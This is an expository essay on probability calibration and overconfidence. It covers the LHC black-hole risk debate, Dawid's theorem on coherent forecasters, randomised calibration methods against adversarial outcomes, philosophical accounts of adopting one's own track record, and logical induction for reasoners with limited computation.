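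The same reasoning partly removes the need for enormous records. Nobody is likely to make the 30,000 flawless claims needed to support 99.99% directly. But two checks that are each right 99% of the time will both fail only once in 10,000 times if their errors are independent, and 299 flawless trials of each check are enough to support the 99% figure. The errors may not be independent, though. A person who believes that 3 × 17 is 41 will make the same mistake on both checks, and it would take a very long record to show that this never happens.

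Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who commented on the essay, raised a different objection. He said that being 99.9999% sure of something does not mean he could produce a million equally safe statements, only that he strongly believes "such a list could exist". This is logically correct. If someone makes 10,000 statements that each deserve 99.99% confidence, about one should be false. But someone who makes one such statement may not be able to think of 9,999 more, because anyone who tried would get bored and start to include weaker ones.

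Some readers tried anyway. One offered "I am not the Duke of Edinburgh" and "Ronald McDonald is not on my roof", and said the hard part was finding statements with a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, since most he thought of were much less likely to be false. Another suggested a long list of things smaller than Jupiter, but those statements are not independent, since a single mistake about Jupiter's size could make thousands of them wrong. A third said that anyone writing 10,000 statements is bound to leave out a "not" somewhere.

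Armstrong's objection defeats the demand for a list, but you still shouldn't give your claim 99.99% if you imagine a complete list of claims that truly have as much evidence behind them and expect several in 10,000 to be false. As a compromise, Armstrong also proposed picking a narrow subject at random, making a hundred equally safe statements about it, and extrapolating. A hundred correct statements rule out only error rates above about 3%, so nearly all the support for 99.99% would have to come from the extrapolation.

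### The collider and the lottery device

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky describes an inconsistency in his own opinions about this risk. He says he would be much more alarmed by a lottery device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider, which implies that he put the collider's chance below one in a million. But he also says he could not make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which implies a chance above one in a million. He compares this to finding that two of his maps disagree, and he refuses to change either one just to make them match.

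Armstrong's distinction is one possible way to resolve this. If Yudkowsky expected to fail because he would fill the list with claims weaker than the one about the collider, his failure would not be evidence about the collider's risk. But if he expected more than one error among a million claims as strong as that one, his view implied a risk above one in a million, and he should have been more worried about the collider than about the device. He doesn't say which of these he expected.

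*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis of black holes at the LHC, told an Oxford conference that the probability of disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The published analysis gave no number. By the formula, a one-in-a-billion chance that the argument is flawed, combined with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it is, would give 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times higher. Mangano's figure may be fair if the physics is right, but someone who might be wrong about the physics should give a higher probability.

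Commenters in the online discussions had made a similar mistake when they gave odds as long as 10²⁵ to one against disaster, on the grounds that cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions for billions of years. But Alexander notes that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might be moving fast enough to pass through the Earth without harming it, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. If you think an argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and would go back to your earlier opinion if it were, then the argument can't reduce your probability of disaster by more than a factor of 100.

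Mangano and Steven Giddings had closed this gap with three arguments. They argued that black holes of this kind should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would have trapped the ones made by cosmic rays long ago. If they neither evaporate nor stay charged, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. A one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake common to all of them would raise this to about one in 1,000, and adding more arguments that shared the mistake would not bring it below that.

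Ord and colleagues admire this analysis but don't think it was enough. They calculate that the probability of disaster would have to be less than about 1.5 in ten million to keep expected deaths below 1,000 in a world of 6.5 billion people. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they think it "overly bold" to assume this without further argument.

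A speaker at the Oxford conference reasoned in this way, giving at least a one-in-1,000 chance that the safety papers were wrong and at least a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if they were. Yudkowsky accepted the reasoning but objected that the speaker had made up the numbers, and that calling a gut feeling "one in a thousand" does not make it a probability. He would rather have debated whether to ban all physics experiments whose safety nobody can prove for certain. He also complained that no new physics paper could ever satisfy such a critic.

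The objection that the numbers are invented holds for the chance of disaster given a flaw, but not for the chance of a flaw. Retractions and dosing errors are weak evidence about the chance of a flaw in a physics paper, but they are evidence. No similar evidence supports a figure for the chance of disaster given a flaw, and there is reason to think that chance is very small, since most of the ways physicists could be wrong about black holes would not make colliders deadly. The complaint about new papers seems wrong, because each independent argument lowers the chance that they all fail, though a shared mistake would limit how far that chance could fall. Ord and colleagues also ask what happens if their own argument is flawed. Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion, their method raises it to one in a million, and there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report should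 be taken at face value. The overall risk would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The LHC has since run for years without causing a catastrophe. This doesn't settle whether the right probability beforehand was one in a million or one in 10⁴⁰, because a safe outcome was almost certain either way.

### The evidence, the person and the comparison group

Much of this dispute comes from treating three questions as one: how strongly the evidence supports a claim, how well a particular person distinguishes claims that deserve 99.99% from claims that deserve 99%, and which other claims to count toward a track record.

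In *Advancing Certainty* (2010), the blogger komponisto argues that a probability measures how much information you have, and that imagining a million statements is misleading because it makes us think of an exhausted speaker who is bound to make a mistake. He suggests imagining instead that you program everything you believe about the world into a computer, feed in the evidence from thousands of criminal trials, and ask how many of its verdicts would be wrong. He argues that past mistakes such as Kelvin's should not worry us much, since we know what went wrong and can correct it, and that anyone who thinks a scientific calculation is overconfident needs a specific reason.

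The computer removes the fatigue that cost de Blanc's friend his $100, but it makes other errors worse. If the program contains one false assumption about how reliable witnesses are, it will apply that assumption to every trial, and hundreds of verdicts may be wrong together. Correcting Kelvin's mistake also doesn't protect us from mistakes we haven't found. The record of earlier scientists is a reason for doubt, though komponisto is right that it is a weaker one where later scientists have removed the causes of the errors. They don't always succeed. In 1941, decades after Kelvin, the recommended value for the speed of light was still wrong by four times its stated margin.

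Experiments suggest that people are poor at telling nearly certain claims from less certain ones. The Oregon volunteers of 1977 were right only 90–96% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one. Some of their answers surely deserved those odds, since people do know their own names and the capital of France, but they gave the same odds for answers that were much less safe. So when someone says "99.99%", the evidence may fully justify it, but a listener who can't see that evidence may still be right to treat the claim as closer to 95%.

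A commenter on *Advancing Certainty* concluded that someone who makes one error per 100,000 calculations should never give a probability below one in 100,000, because an opponent could profit by betting against the errors. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* (2008) proposed a floor of about one in 1,000 for events we know nothing else about, citing research that people rarely get their error rate below 0.5% per action without deliberate checking. The same research suggests that a round of checking finds about 80% of errors. If every round were that effective, an error rate of 0.5% would fall to 0.1% after one round and 0.004% after three.

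A floor on probabilities fails as a universal rule. Suppose that 1,001 theories each predict that the Earth will end tomorrow in a different way. If each must get at least a one-in-1,000 chance, the probabilities add up to more than 100%. Similarly, if no claim can be more than 99.99% certain, there must be at least a one-in-10,000 chance that lightning will strike everyone on Earth tomorrow, and we should expect that to happen about once every 27 years. The argument-error formula avoids these absurdities because the fallback probability can be as small as the case requires. Even if our theory of lightning is wrong, lightning is still extremely unlikely to strike eight billion people in one day.

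Choosing the comparison group is the hardest of the three problems because a single claim belongs to many groups. For example, "the collider is safe" is a conclusion of a scientific paper, and perhaps one paper in a few hundred is seriously flawed. The claim also contradicts a warning from a small minority of scientists, and one commenter guessed that such minorities are right about one time in 1,000. It also denies a prophecy that the world will end, and every such prophecy so far has been false. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a prophecy that came true.

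No formula picks out the right group, but the best groups contain claims that could go wrong in the same way. For "53 is prime", the relevant group is numbers that somebody tested by the same method and with the same care. The bets on primes belong to a different group, because a tired man made them at midnight, going by whether each number looked prime. For the collider, the group would be safety arguments that extend well-tested physics to conditions nobody has created before. There are only a handful of those, too few for their success rate to support even 99% confidence, so most of the confidence has to come from the physics itself and from how many independent arguments agree.

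## What a reasoner can claim about its own calibration

A forecaster who knows that other people's 99% claims often fail 10% or 20% of the time has good reason to suspect her own. But in 1982, Dawid proved that if she obeys the laws of probability and learns each outcome before making the next forecast, she must be certain that her forecasts will prove calibrated in the long run. Dawid found this result so hard to accept that it shook his confidence in the theory of coherence.

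### Dawid's theorem

Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day. Let Yᵢ be 1 if it rains on day i and 0 if it doesn't, and let Fᵢ be the probability she gave, based on everything she knew the day before. A critic chooses which days to test her on. He can use any rule, such as "days with a forecast between 98.9% and 99.1%", provided he decides on each day before its weather is known. Otherwise he could simply choose the dry days. After k days, let pₖ be the share of the chosen days on which it rained, and let fₖ be the average forecast for those days. If the critic never stops choosing days, then

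P(pₖ − fₖ → 0 as k → ∞) = 1

P is the forecaster's own probability, so the theorem shows that she must expect to be calibrated but doesn't guarantee that she will be. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but at least one of the forecasts will probably be wrong within a week.

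To see why the theorem holds, suppose that every evening the forecaster names a median for tomorrow's high in Denver, a temperature she thinks the high is equally likely to be above or below. She has already used her experience to choose the median, so she gives "above" a 50% chance whatever has happened so far. To her, the record of highs above and below her medians is therefore like a series of fair coin tosses, and she is certain that half the highs will be above in the long run. Similarly, she gives each of her 99% ranges a 1% chance of missing, however many have missed before.

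The general proof treats each difference Yᵢ − Fᵢ as the forecaster's gain on a bet that she considers fair. It divides her gain on the first chosen day by 1, on the second by 2, and so on, and adds up the results. No single gain has a variance above 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), or about 0.41. With probability 1, a running total of fair bets with bounded variance converges to a finite value. This total can converge only if the average gain, pₖ − fₖ, shrinks to zero.

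### Bad records and recalibration

Suppose the high was above the forecaster's median on 80 of the first 100 days. By her own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more such days was about one in 1.8 billion. She can raise tomorrow's median as much as she likes, but once she has stated it, she can't also say that her medians tend to be too low. Dawid concluded that a coherent forecaster must completely discount the possibility of being miscalibrated, "however strong the evidence against him might be". If the high had fallen outside 20 of her 100 ranges at 99%, she would have to attribute the misses to luck, although by her own figures the chance of this was about two in 10²⁰.

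A coherent forecaster can still learn from the weather. If she starts out thinking that every long-run frequency of rain is equally likely, and that the days are otherwise unrelated, her forecast after r rainy days out of n is (r + 1)/(n + 2). As long as the observed frequency approaches a limit, her forecasts approach the same limit and become calibrated. But if it rains exactly every other day, she will keep forecasting about 50%, and a critic who checks only the days after rain will find that all of them are dry. She can't learn this pattern because she gave it a probability of zero at the start.

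Dawid also concluded that a coherent forecaster can't recalibrate. Suppose her 99% claims have been right 80% of the time, so she decides to say 80% whenever she would have said 99%. She now seems to have two probabilities for the same event. She could reply that 99% was her opinion before she looked at her record and 80% is her opinion afterwards. This is a good reply if she answered a batch of trivia questions and saw her score only at the end. But a daily forecaster already knew her record when she arrived at 99%, so she has learned nothing new that could justify the change.

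A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated gives miscalibration a probability of zero. This breaks Cromwell's rule against giving possible events zero probability, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated. Dawid recommends treating your own probabilities the way doctors treat a diagnostic computer program, using them while they seem to work and changing them when they conflict with the results. He admits that this approach is incoherent and that nothing guarantees it will work any better.

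Kadane thought the theorem's conclusion was reasonable but saw a problem in applying it to people. Dawid's forecaster must never forget anything, and she must be able to list everything she might ever learn, including meteorological theories not yet thought of, and say how each would change her forecasts. Such a forecaster would already have decided how to respond to every possible record, including a terrible one. Nobody can do this, which is also why computer scientists have developed methods such as logical induction for reasoners with limited computing power. A real forecaster who recalibrates is usually dealing with a situation she never planned for, so she isn't going back on an earlier decision.

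### An opponent who knows the forecast

Dawid left open whether some coherent forecaster could be calibrated however the weather turned out. In 1985, David Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that this is impossible. He imagined weather that depends on the forecast. If the forecast probability of rain, x, is 50% or less, it rains with probability x + 50%. If x is higher, it rains with probability 100% − x. It therefore rains after 80% of the 30% forecasts and 1% of the 99% forecasts, and no forecast matches how often it rains afterward.

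Dawid replied with a simpler example, in which an opponent makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. The table shows the results for a forecaster who uses the (r + 1)/(n + 2) rule.

| Day | Snowy days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 50% | No snow |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 33% | Snow |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 50% | No snow |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 40% | Snow |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 50% | No snow |
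| 6 | 2 of 5 | 43% | Snow |

The pattern continues forever. It never snows after a 50% forecast and always snows after a lower one. Noticing the pattern doesn't help the forecaster. If she says 1% on day 7, it will snow, and if she says 99%, it won't. The opponent can do this to anyone whose method produces a single definite number from the past, making every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points in a direction he controls.

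Unlike the weather, people respond to forecasts. If enough drivers hear that a road is 99% certain to be jammed, they may avoid it and leave it clear.

The forecaster in the table is almost perfectly calibrated if we put forecasts of 49% and 50% in the same bin, because her later forecasts are all close to 50% and it snows on half of the days. The opponent succeeds only because the ordinary definition of calibration separates forecasts that are almost the same.

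### Randomised forecasts

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows how a forecaster can beat the opponent by choosing at random between two or more probabilities. The opponent may know her method and all her past forecasts, but he must choose the weather before he sees which probability she has drawn. Whatever he does, she can make her calibration error as small as she likes in the long run.

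Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof in *Calibration*. If the opponent had to announce his plan first, including any random choices in it, the forecaster could calculate the true probability of snow each day and round it to the nearest value on a fine grid. She would then be almost perfectly calibrated. The game has a finite number of strategies, and one player's loss is the other's gain. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in such games, a player who can randomise does just as well by going first as by going second. So the forecaster must have a randomised method that works even if she doesn't know the opponent's plan.

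The minimax proof doesn't provide a practical method, but *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes one simple enough to do by hand. For each forecast value, the forecaster tracks a gap, which is the number of times it snowed on days she gave that forecast minus the number she should have expected. Suppose she has said 40% on ten days and it snowed on six of them, for a gap of 6 − 4 = +2, and she has said 50% on ten other days and it snowed on one, for a gap of 1 − 5 = −4. For her next forecast, she picks 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the gaps.

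If it snows, the gap at 40% widens if she picked 40%, and the gap at 50% narrows if she picked 50%. If it doesn't snow, the reverse happens. The sum of the squared gaps rises by an average of 0.59 if it snows and 0.46 if it doesn't. The opponent could have raised the sum by 2.76 if she had simply said 40%, or by 4.25 if she had simply said 50%. When a forecast's gap is exactly zero, she uses that forecast without randomising. A slight variant of the method guarantees a long-run error of at most half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, or half a percentage point if she uses whole percentages.

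Like any limit on expected calibration error, this guarantee is weak for rare forecasts. If only one forecast in 200 is a 99% claim, those claims could all be false without violating the guarantee.

The forecaster doesn't have to randomise if the critic pools nearby forecasts smoothly instead of separating them. Foster and Hart show that a deterministic method can then guarantee calibration, even if the opponent sees each forecast before choosing the weather. Such a critic would find little miscalibration in the table's forecasts.

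### How fast the error shrinks

The usual measure of calibration is the total size of the gaps, ignoring their signs. Dividing this total by the number of forecasts, T, gives the expected calibration error. Foster and Vohra's method keeps the total below a constant times T^(2/3), so making eight times as many forecasts halves the bound on the average error. No method can guarantee a total that grows more slowly than √T, because the opponent can decide each day's outcome by tossing a fair coin, and chance alone will then produce gaps of that size.

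These limits stood for two decades. In *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020), Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant proved that an opponent can always force a total calibration error of order T^0.528. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) raised this to T^0.54389 and proved that some forecasting method does better than T^(2/3), but not by how much. In *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first definite upper bound below T^(2/3) in October, T^0.662942288.

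The table shows what these rates mean for a forecaster who wants an average error of one percentage point. The proofs don't give values for the constants, so the last column uses 1 for all of them.

| Total error | What it is | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| T^(2/3) | Guaranteed by the 1998 method | 1,000,000 |
| T^0.6629 | Best guarantee in October 2026 | 860,000 |
| T^0.5439 | No method can guarantee less | 24,000 |

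The recent results all come from a game played on a row of cells. The first player points to an empty cell, and the second puts a plus or a minus in it. Before placing the sign, the second player may erase any minuses to the left of the cell and any pluses to its right. She wants to leave as few signs as possible. A plus stands for a forecast value that has been too low so far. If the next event is less likely than that value, the forecaster can use the value again to cancel some of the error, just as the player can erase a plus to the right of the chosen cell. Dai and Fishelson found a better strategy for placing the signs and a more efficient way to turn it into forecasts.

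Their proof uses the minimax theorem, so it doesn't provide a fast method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) provides one, with an exponent slightly below 2/3. For smooth calibration error, which gives similar forecasts similar weights, *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proved in November that the lowest possible total error is of order √T.

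### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra's forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the weather, so many people find her success hollow. Foster and Hart suggest calling what she does "backcasting" rather than "forecasting", since each day's choice only repairs her past record. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day.

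A stricter test doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a result after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always pass someone who knows the true probabilities. Someone who knows nothing can pass any such test, whatever the outcomes, by randomising their forecasts. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) concludes that such tests essentially cannot reject an expert who sets out to game them.

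One way around this is to use a test that an ignorant forecaster may need an enormous amount of computing power to pass. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test in which the outcomes spell out a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster without knowledge can pass only by factoring such numbers, which nobody is thought to be able to do quickly. Another way is to compare forecasters. In the alternating example, one has a Brier score of 0 and the other 0.25.

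Calibration still has a practical use. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that forecasts are calibrated in the long run exactly when people who act on them have no regret, whatever their goals, as long as the possible gains and losses are limited. "No regret" means that they couldn't have done better on average by always responding to some forecast with a different action. Because this is an average over all forecasts, it doesn't protect someone who acts only on forecasts above 99% if such forecasts are too rare.

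Foster and Hart also found a way to recalibrate an expert's forecasts, which they call calibeating. Whenever she says 99%, you announce how often she has been right when she said 99% before, and you do the same for every other number she uses. In the long run, your Brier score will be at least as good as hers would have been if she had replaced each of her numbers with its true hit rate from the start. This holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, so it partly answers Dawid's worry that recalibration comes with no guarantee. But the guarantee is slow to take effect. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) proves that bringing an existing forecaster's calibration error below ε, while hardly worsening her score, takes a number of forecasts proportional to 1/ε³, and that no method can do it with fewer.

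### Is Bayesian certainty arrogant?

The opponent who controls the snow can make any forecaster who doesn't randomize fail on some sequences. The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1985 that each such forecaster fails on uncountably many. Dawid replied that these sequences must still be rare in some sense, because every coherent forecaster whose method a computer could carry out assigns them a total probability of zero.

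The philosopher Gordon Belot argues in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that calibration failures are the normal case. In a game that illustrates why, two players take turns extending a weather record, each adding as many days as they like. On her turns, the second player makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%, until the average error is at least 25 percentage points on either the days with forecasts below 50% or the other days. Whatever the first player adds, she can do this again on her next turn, so the forecaster is not calibrated in the long run. Topologists call a set of sequences "meagre", or negligible, if the second player can always keep the record out of it. The sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated are therefore meagre. Belot also shows that no computable forecasting method is calibrated on a sequence that is typical in this sense.

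A coherent forecaster is thus certain that she will succeed, even though she knows that success is rare among the possibilities she is considering. Belot thinks this certainty is arrogant and counts against the idea that rationality requires coherence.

One reply is that a meagre set can still be highly probable. The sequences of coin tosses in which half the tosses come up heads are also meagre, because the second player can always add enough heads to push the share above 75%. Yet hardly anyone thinks it arrogant to be sure that a fair coin will land heads half the time in the long run. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), which answers a related argument of Belot's, Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues similarly argued that following the topological standard would itself force people to hold extreme opinions about long-run frequencies.

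Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the certainty depends on countable additivity, a rule that extends the addition of probabilities to infinitely many events. A Bayesian who rejects this rule can doubt that her opinions will converge on the truth. This helps with the infinite future, but Dawid's practical problem remains because calculating the one in 1.8 billion chance of 80 highs above the median in 100 days takes only ordinary addition and multiplication. A forecaster who rejects the rule still has to attribute such a record to luck.

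Belot accepts that the result is not a special problem for statisticians who use Bayesian methods as a practical tool. Frank Lad was similarly relaxed in *The calibration question*. He thought a forecaster could reasonably blame luck for a bad record, but had to weigh that explanation against her sense of how inadequate her knowledge was.

Belot's argument doesn't show that a forecaster is likely to fail, since that depends on which sequences are probable. But her certainty that she will succeed isn't evidence that she will, because someone in Kadane's example who believes it rains on odd-numbered days is just as certain.

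### Adopting your own track record

Philosophers have discussed the same problem without assuming an ideally coherent forecaster. Suppose you learn that your 99% claims have been right 80% of the time. They ask how confident you should be when you then weigh the evidence on a new question and again feel 99% sure.

If a thermometer has been right 80% of the time, and you know nothing else about today's temperature, you should be 80% confident in its reading. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White considered whether you should treat your own judgement the same way. Under this rule, if you expected your judgement to be 80% reliable before you looked at the evidence, you should be 80% confident in your conclusion. White explored both the rule's appeal and its difficulties.

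Sherrilyn Roush defended a version of the rule in *Second Guessing* (2009) and expressed it as a formula:

P(q | you believe q to degree x, and such beliefs are right with frequency y) = y

Suppose you are 99% confident in q, but you know that the objective probability of q when you are that confident is 80%. Your probability for q should then be 80%. Roush argues that your confidence should match an objective probability when you know it. She rejects the usual Bayesian assumption that you should trust your own degree of belief, which would make the answer 99%. She also rejects the assumption that people know their own beliefs perfectly.

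This suggests an answer to Dawid's question of how one event can have two probabilities. The 99% is a fact about your first reaction, which you can use as evidence, like a thermometer reading, in reaching your considered opinion of 80%. Recalibration is incoherent only if the 99% already took everything into account, including your record, and for most people it doesn't. But the theorem then applies to the 80%, so if you have considered everything in reaching it, you can't also believe that your 80% claims are too high.

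Correcting each of your probabilities separately to match your track record can still break the laws of probability. Suppose exactly one of ten candidates will win an election, and you give the favourite 91% and each of the others 1%. If your 91% claims have been right 80% of the time and your 1% claims have been right 5% of the time, the corrected figures add up to 80% + 9 × 5% = 125%. You would then regard $125 as a fair price for a set of ten tickets, one for each candidate, even though only the winner's ticket pays out, and it pays $100. You can shrink the figures until they add up to 100%, but then they no longer match your record.

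Another difficulty arises when you have misread the evidence. Suppose an anaesthetist who has been awake all night must choose between two doses. She knows that doctors in her condition choose correctly 80% of the time. The patient's chart clearly supports dose B, but she mistakenly concludes that dose A is right. On the thermometer view, she should be 80% confident in A. *Respecting All the Evidence* (Sliwa and Horowitz, 2015) argues that she should be 80% confident in B, because the chart supports B and her tiredness is a reason to be less sure of B, not a reason to favour A.

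Miriam Schoenfield argued in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015) that neither version is satisfactory. If the anaesthetist should be 80% confident in whatever she concludes, that confidence would be rational however carelessly she reasoned from the chart. If she should be 80% confident in whatever the chart supports, she may have to favour a dose that she has just rejected. She can also follow this second version only by reading the chart correctly. That undermines the reason for consulting her record, which was that she couldn't rely on her reading.

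In *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018), Schoenfield traced the dispute to two ways of judging a plan, by how well it works when people carry it out perfectly and by how well it works when they merely try to. Suppose the anaesthetist faces many charts that each support one dose at 99%. If she always read them correctly and said 99%, her average Brier score would be about 0.01, which no rule that ignores the charts could match. But she picks the right dose only 80% of the time, so she will average 0.196 if she tries to follow this plan and 0.16 if she plans to say 80% instead. Schoenfield showed that proper scoring rules favour ignoring your track record when plans are judged the first way, and matching your confidence to it when they are judged the second way.

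The second way is the better guide to what the anaesthetist should tell a surgeon. She can't tell from her own reasoning whether she has misread this chart, and the surgeon has to act on her judgement, not a perfect reader's. She can truthfully say that the chart seems to support dose A at 99%, provided she adds that her judgements of this kind are right about 80% of the time.

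## Calibrated probabilities with limited computation

The coherent forecaster in Dawid's theorem must also be certain of every provable mathematical fact. For example, if the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. Under the laws of probability, whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim itself, so she must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, she must give the claim that it is a probability of zero, so she can't assign 10% in either case.

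Yet 10% for each of the ten possible values is sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. Her uncertainty is logical uncertainty, which concerns facts that mathematics has already settled but that she hasn't worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with uncertainty about a coin toss. You can work out the digit by thinking for longer, but not how a hidden coin landed. Similarly, a mathematician with a lot of evidence for a conjecture but no proof might give it 95%. If the conjecture later turns out to be provable, that probability was incoherent but not unreasonable.

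The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. One way to weaken the rule is to apply it only after someone has proved that one claim follows from another. This permits 10% for the digit, but it also permits 3% or 60%, because it doesn't restrict the probabilities people can assign before they have a proof.

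The betting argument for coherence is also too demanding. Suppose you regard $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit is sure to profit from you. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with noting that, to rule out all such losses, you would have to know every logical fact that any bookmaker might know. They avoid this requirement by limiting the bookmakers.

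### How logical induction works

In logical induction, a program puts a price between $0 and $1 on every sentence of a formal mathematical language and revises the prices each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. A separate, slow mechanical process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

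Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a program, and the time it takes to choose its trades for day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and use it as a rough definition of what is feasible to compute. A trader programmed with basic arithmetic might buy four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents and sell three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, paying a net $3.45 for a position worth $4.

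A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, and the proof comes out on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day has about $50 at risk by then. From day 100 on, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If a theorem states that at least one of two such sentences is true, ten shares in each are worth at least $10 together. A trader who can keep buying all twenty shares for $5 will make unlimited gains.

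A logical inductor is a program whose prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit. A trader who knows one digit of pi can make some money, but the gain is limited because the price of a bet on that digit eventually rises to $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a program exists by describing one. Each day it does the following:

1. It takes the next trader from a list that includes every polynomial-time trader.
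2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's trades so that the copy can't lose more than its budget.
3. It merges all the copies into a single trading firm. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so the whole firm can never lose more than $2.
4. It works out how the firm would trade at various prices and chooses prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

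The firm's total gains over all time are therefore less than $1. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. The firm owns a fixed share of that copy and can lose at most $2 on the others, so its own gains would be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit.

Step 4 works only if suitable prices exist. Without restrictions on traders, they may not exist for a sentence such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader who buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise would make money at any price. The definition of a trader excludes this strategy by requiring trades to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must then do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to many sentences at once, guaranteeing a set of prices at which the firm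 buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and so can't gain anything. The program searches for prices close enough to these.

### Calibration and distant digits

Dawid's forecaster is certain that she will be calibrated, but she may be wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues instead prove that their inductor is calibrated, judged by how often the sentences are actually true. The theorem covers any infinite list of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write out, provided that each sentence can be proved or disproved. Suppose the inductor's probability for the nth sentence on day n is between 98.5% and 99.5% for infinitely many n. If the share of true sentences among these converges, its limit lies in the same range.

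The share of true sentences may never converge. For example, a list might come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, where each cluster has its own very distant digit of pi, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. Someone who can't predict these digits should give every sentence 50%. But after a cluster of a billion true sentences, at least 90% of the list so far is true, and after a false cluster of that size, at least 90% is false. The probabilities are reasonable, yet they look badly calibrated most of the time. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the observed share keeps returning to the right range, or arbitrarily close to it.

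A second theorem concerns bias, the difference between the average probability and the share of true sentences. It applies to any infinite part of the list chosen by an efficient rule that changes gradually with the prices. If the bias on that part converges, it converges to zero. A third theorem guarantees convergence if the inductor has good feedback, meaning that a polynomial-time program can find out whether each chosen sentence was true before the next forecast is due. The clusters don't meet this condition because thousands of forecasts are due before anyone can calculate the digit that decides them.

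A trader with polynomial time on day n can calculate the nth digit of pi, so Garrabrant and colleagues instead use positions given by the fast-growing Ackermann function. Its first three values here are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. On day n, the inductor prices the claim that the digit at the nth of these positions is a 7. If no efficient rule can pick out positions where the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten, the price converges to 10 cents.

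To see why, suppose the price stayed at 12 cents. A trader could sell a share, wait until the digit is known, then sell another. It would take in 12 cents per share and pay out 10 on average. By staking only a small fraction of its money each time, it could never lose more than it started with, and its wealth would grow without limit. If the price stayed at 8 cents, it could profit by buying shares instead. The ten prices for a single position must also approach a total of $1. If they added up to $1.20, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and pay out only $1 when the digit was known.

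### What a logical inductor can conclude about itself

The formal language can describe programs, so it includes sentences about the inductor's own probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's estimates of its own probabilities become accurate over time. For example, if its probability for the nth sentence on day n is between 70% and 80%, and not almost exactly at either end of that range, it gives a probability close to 100% to the statement that its probability is in that range.

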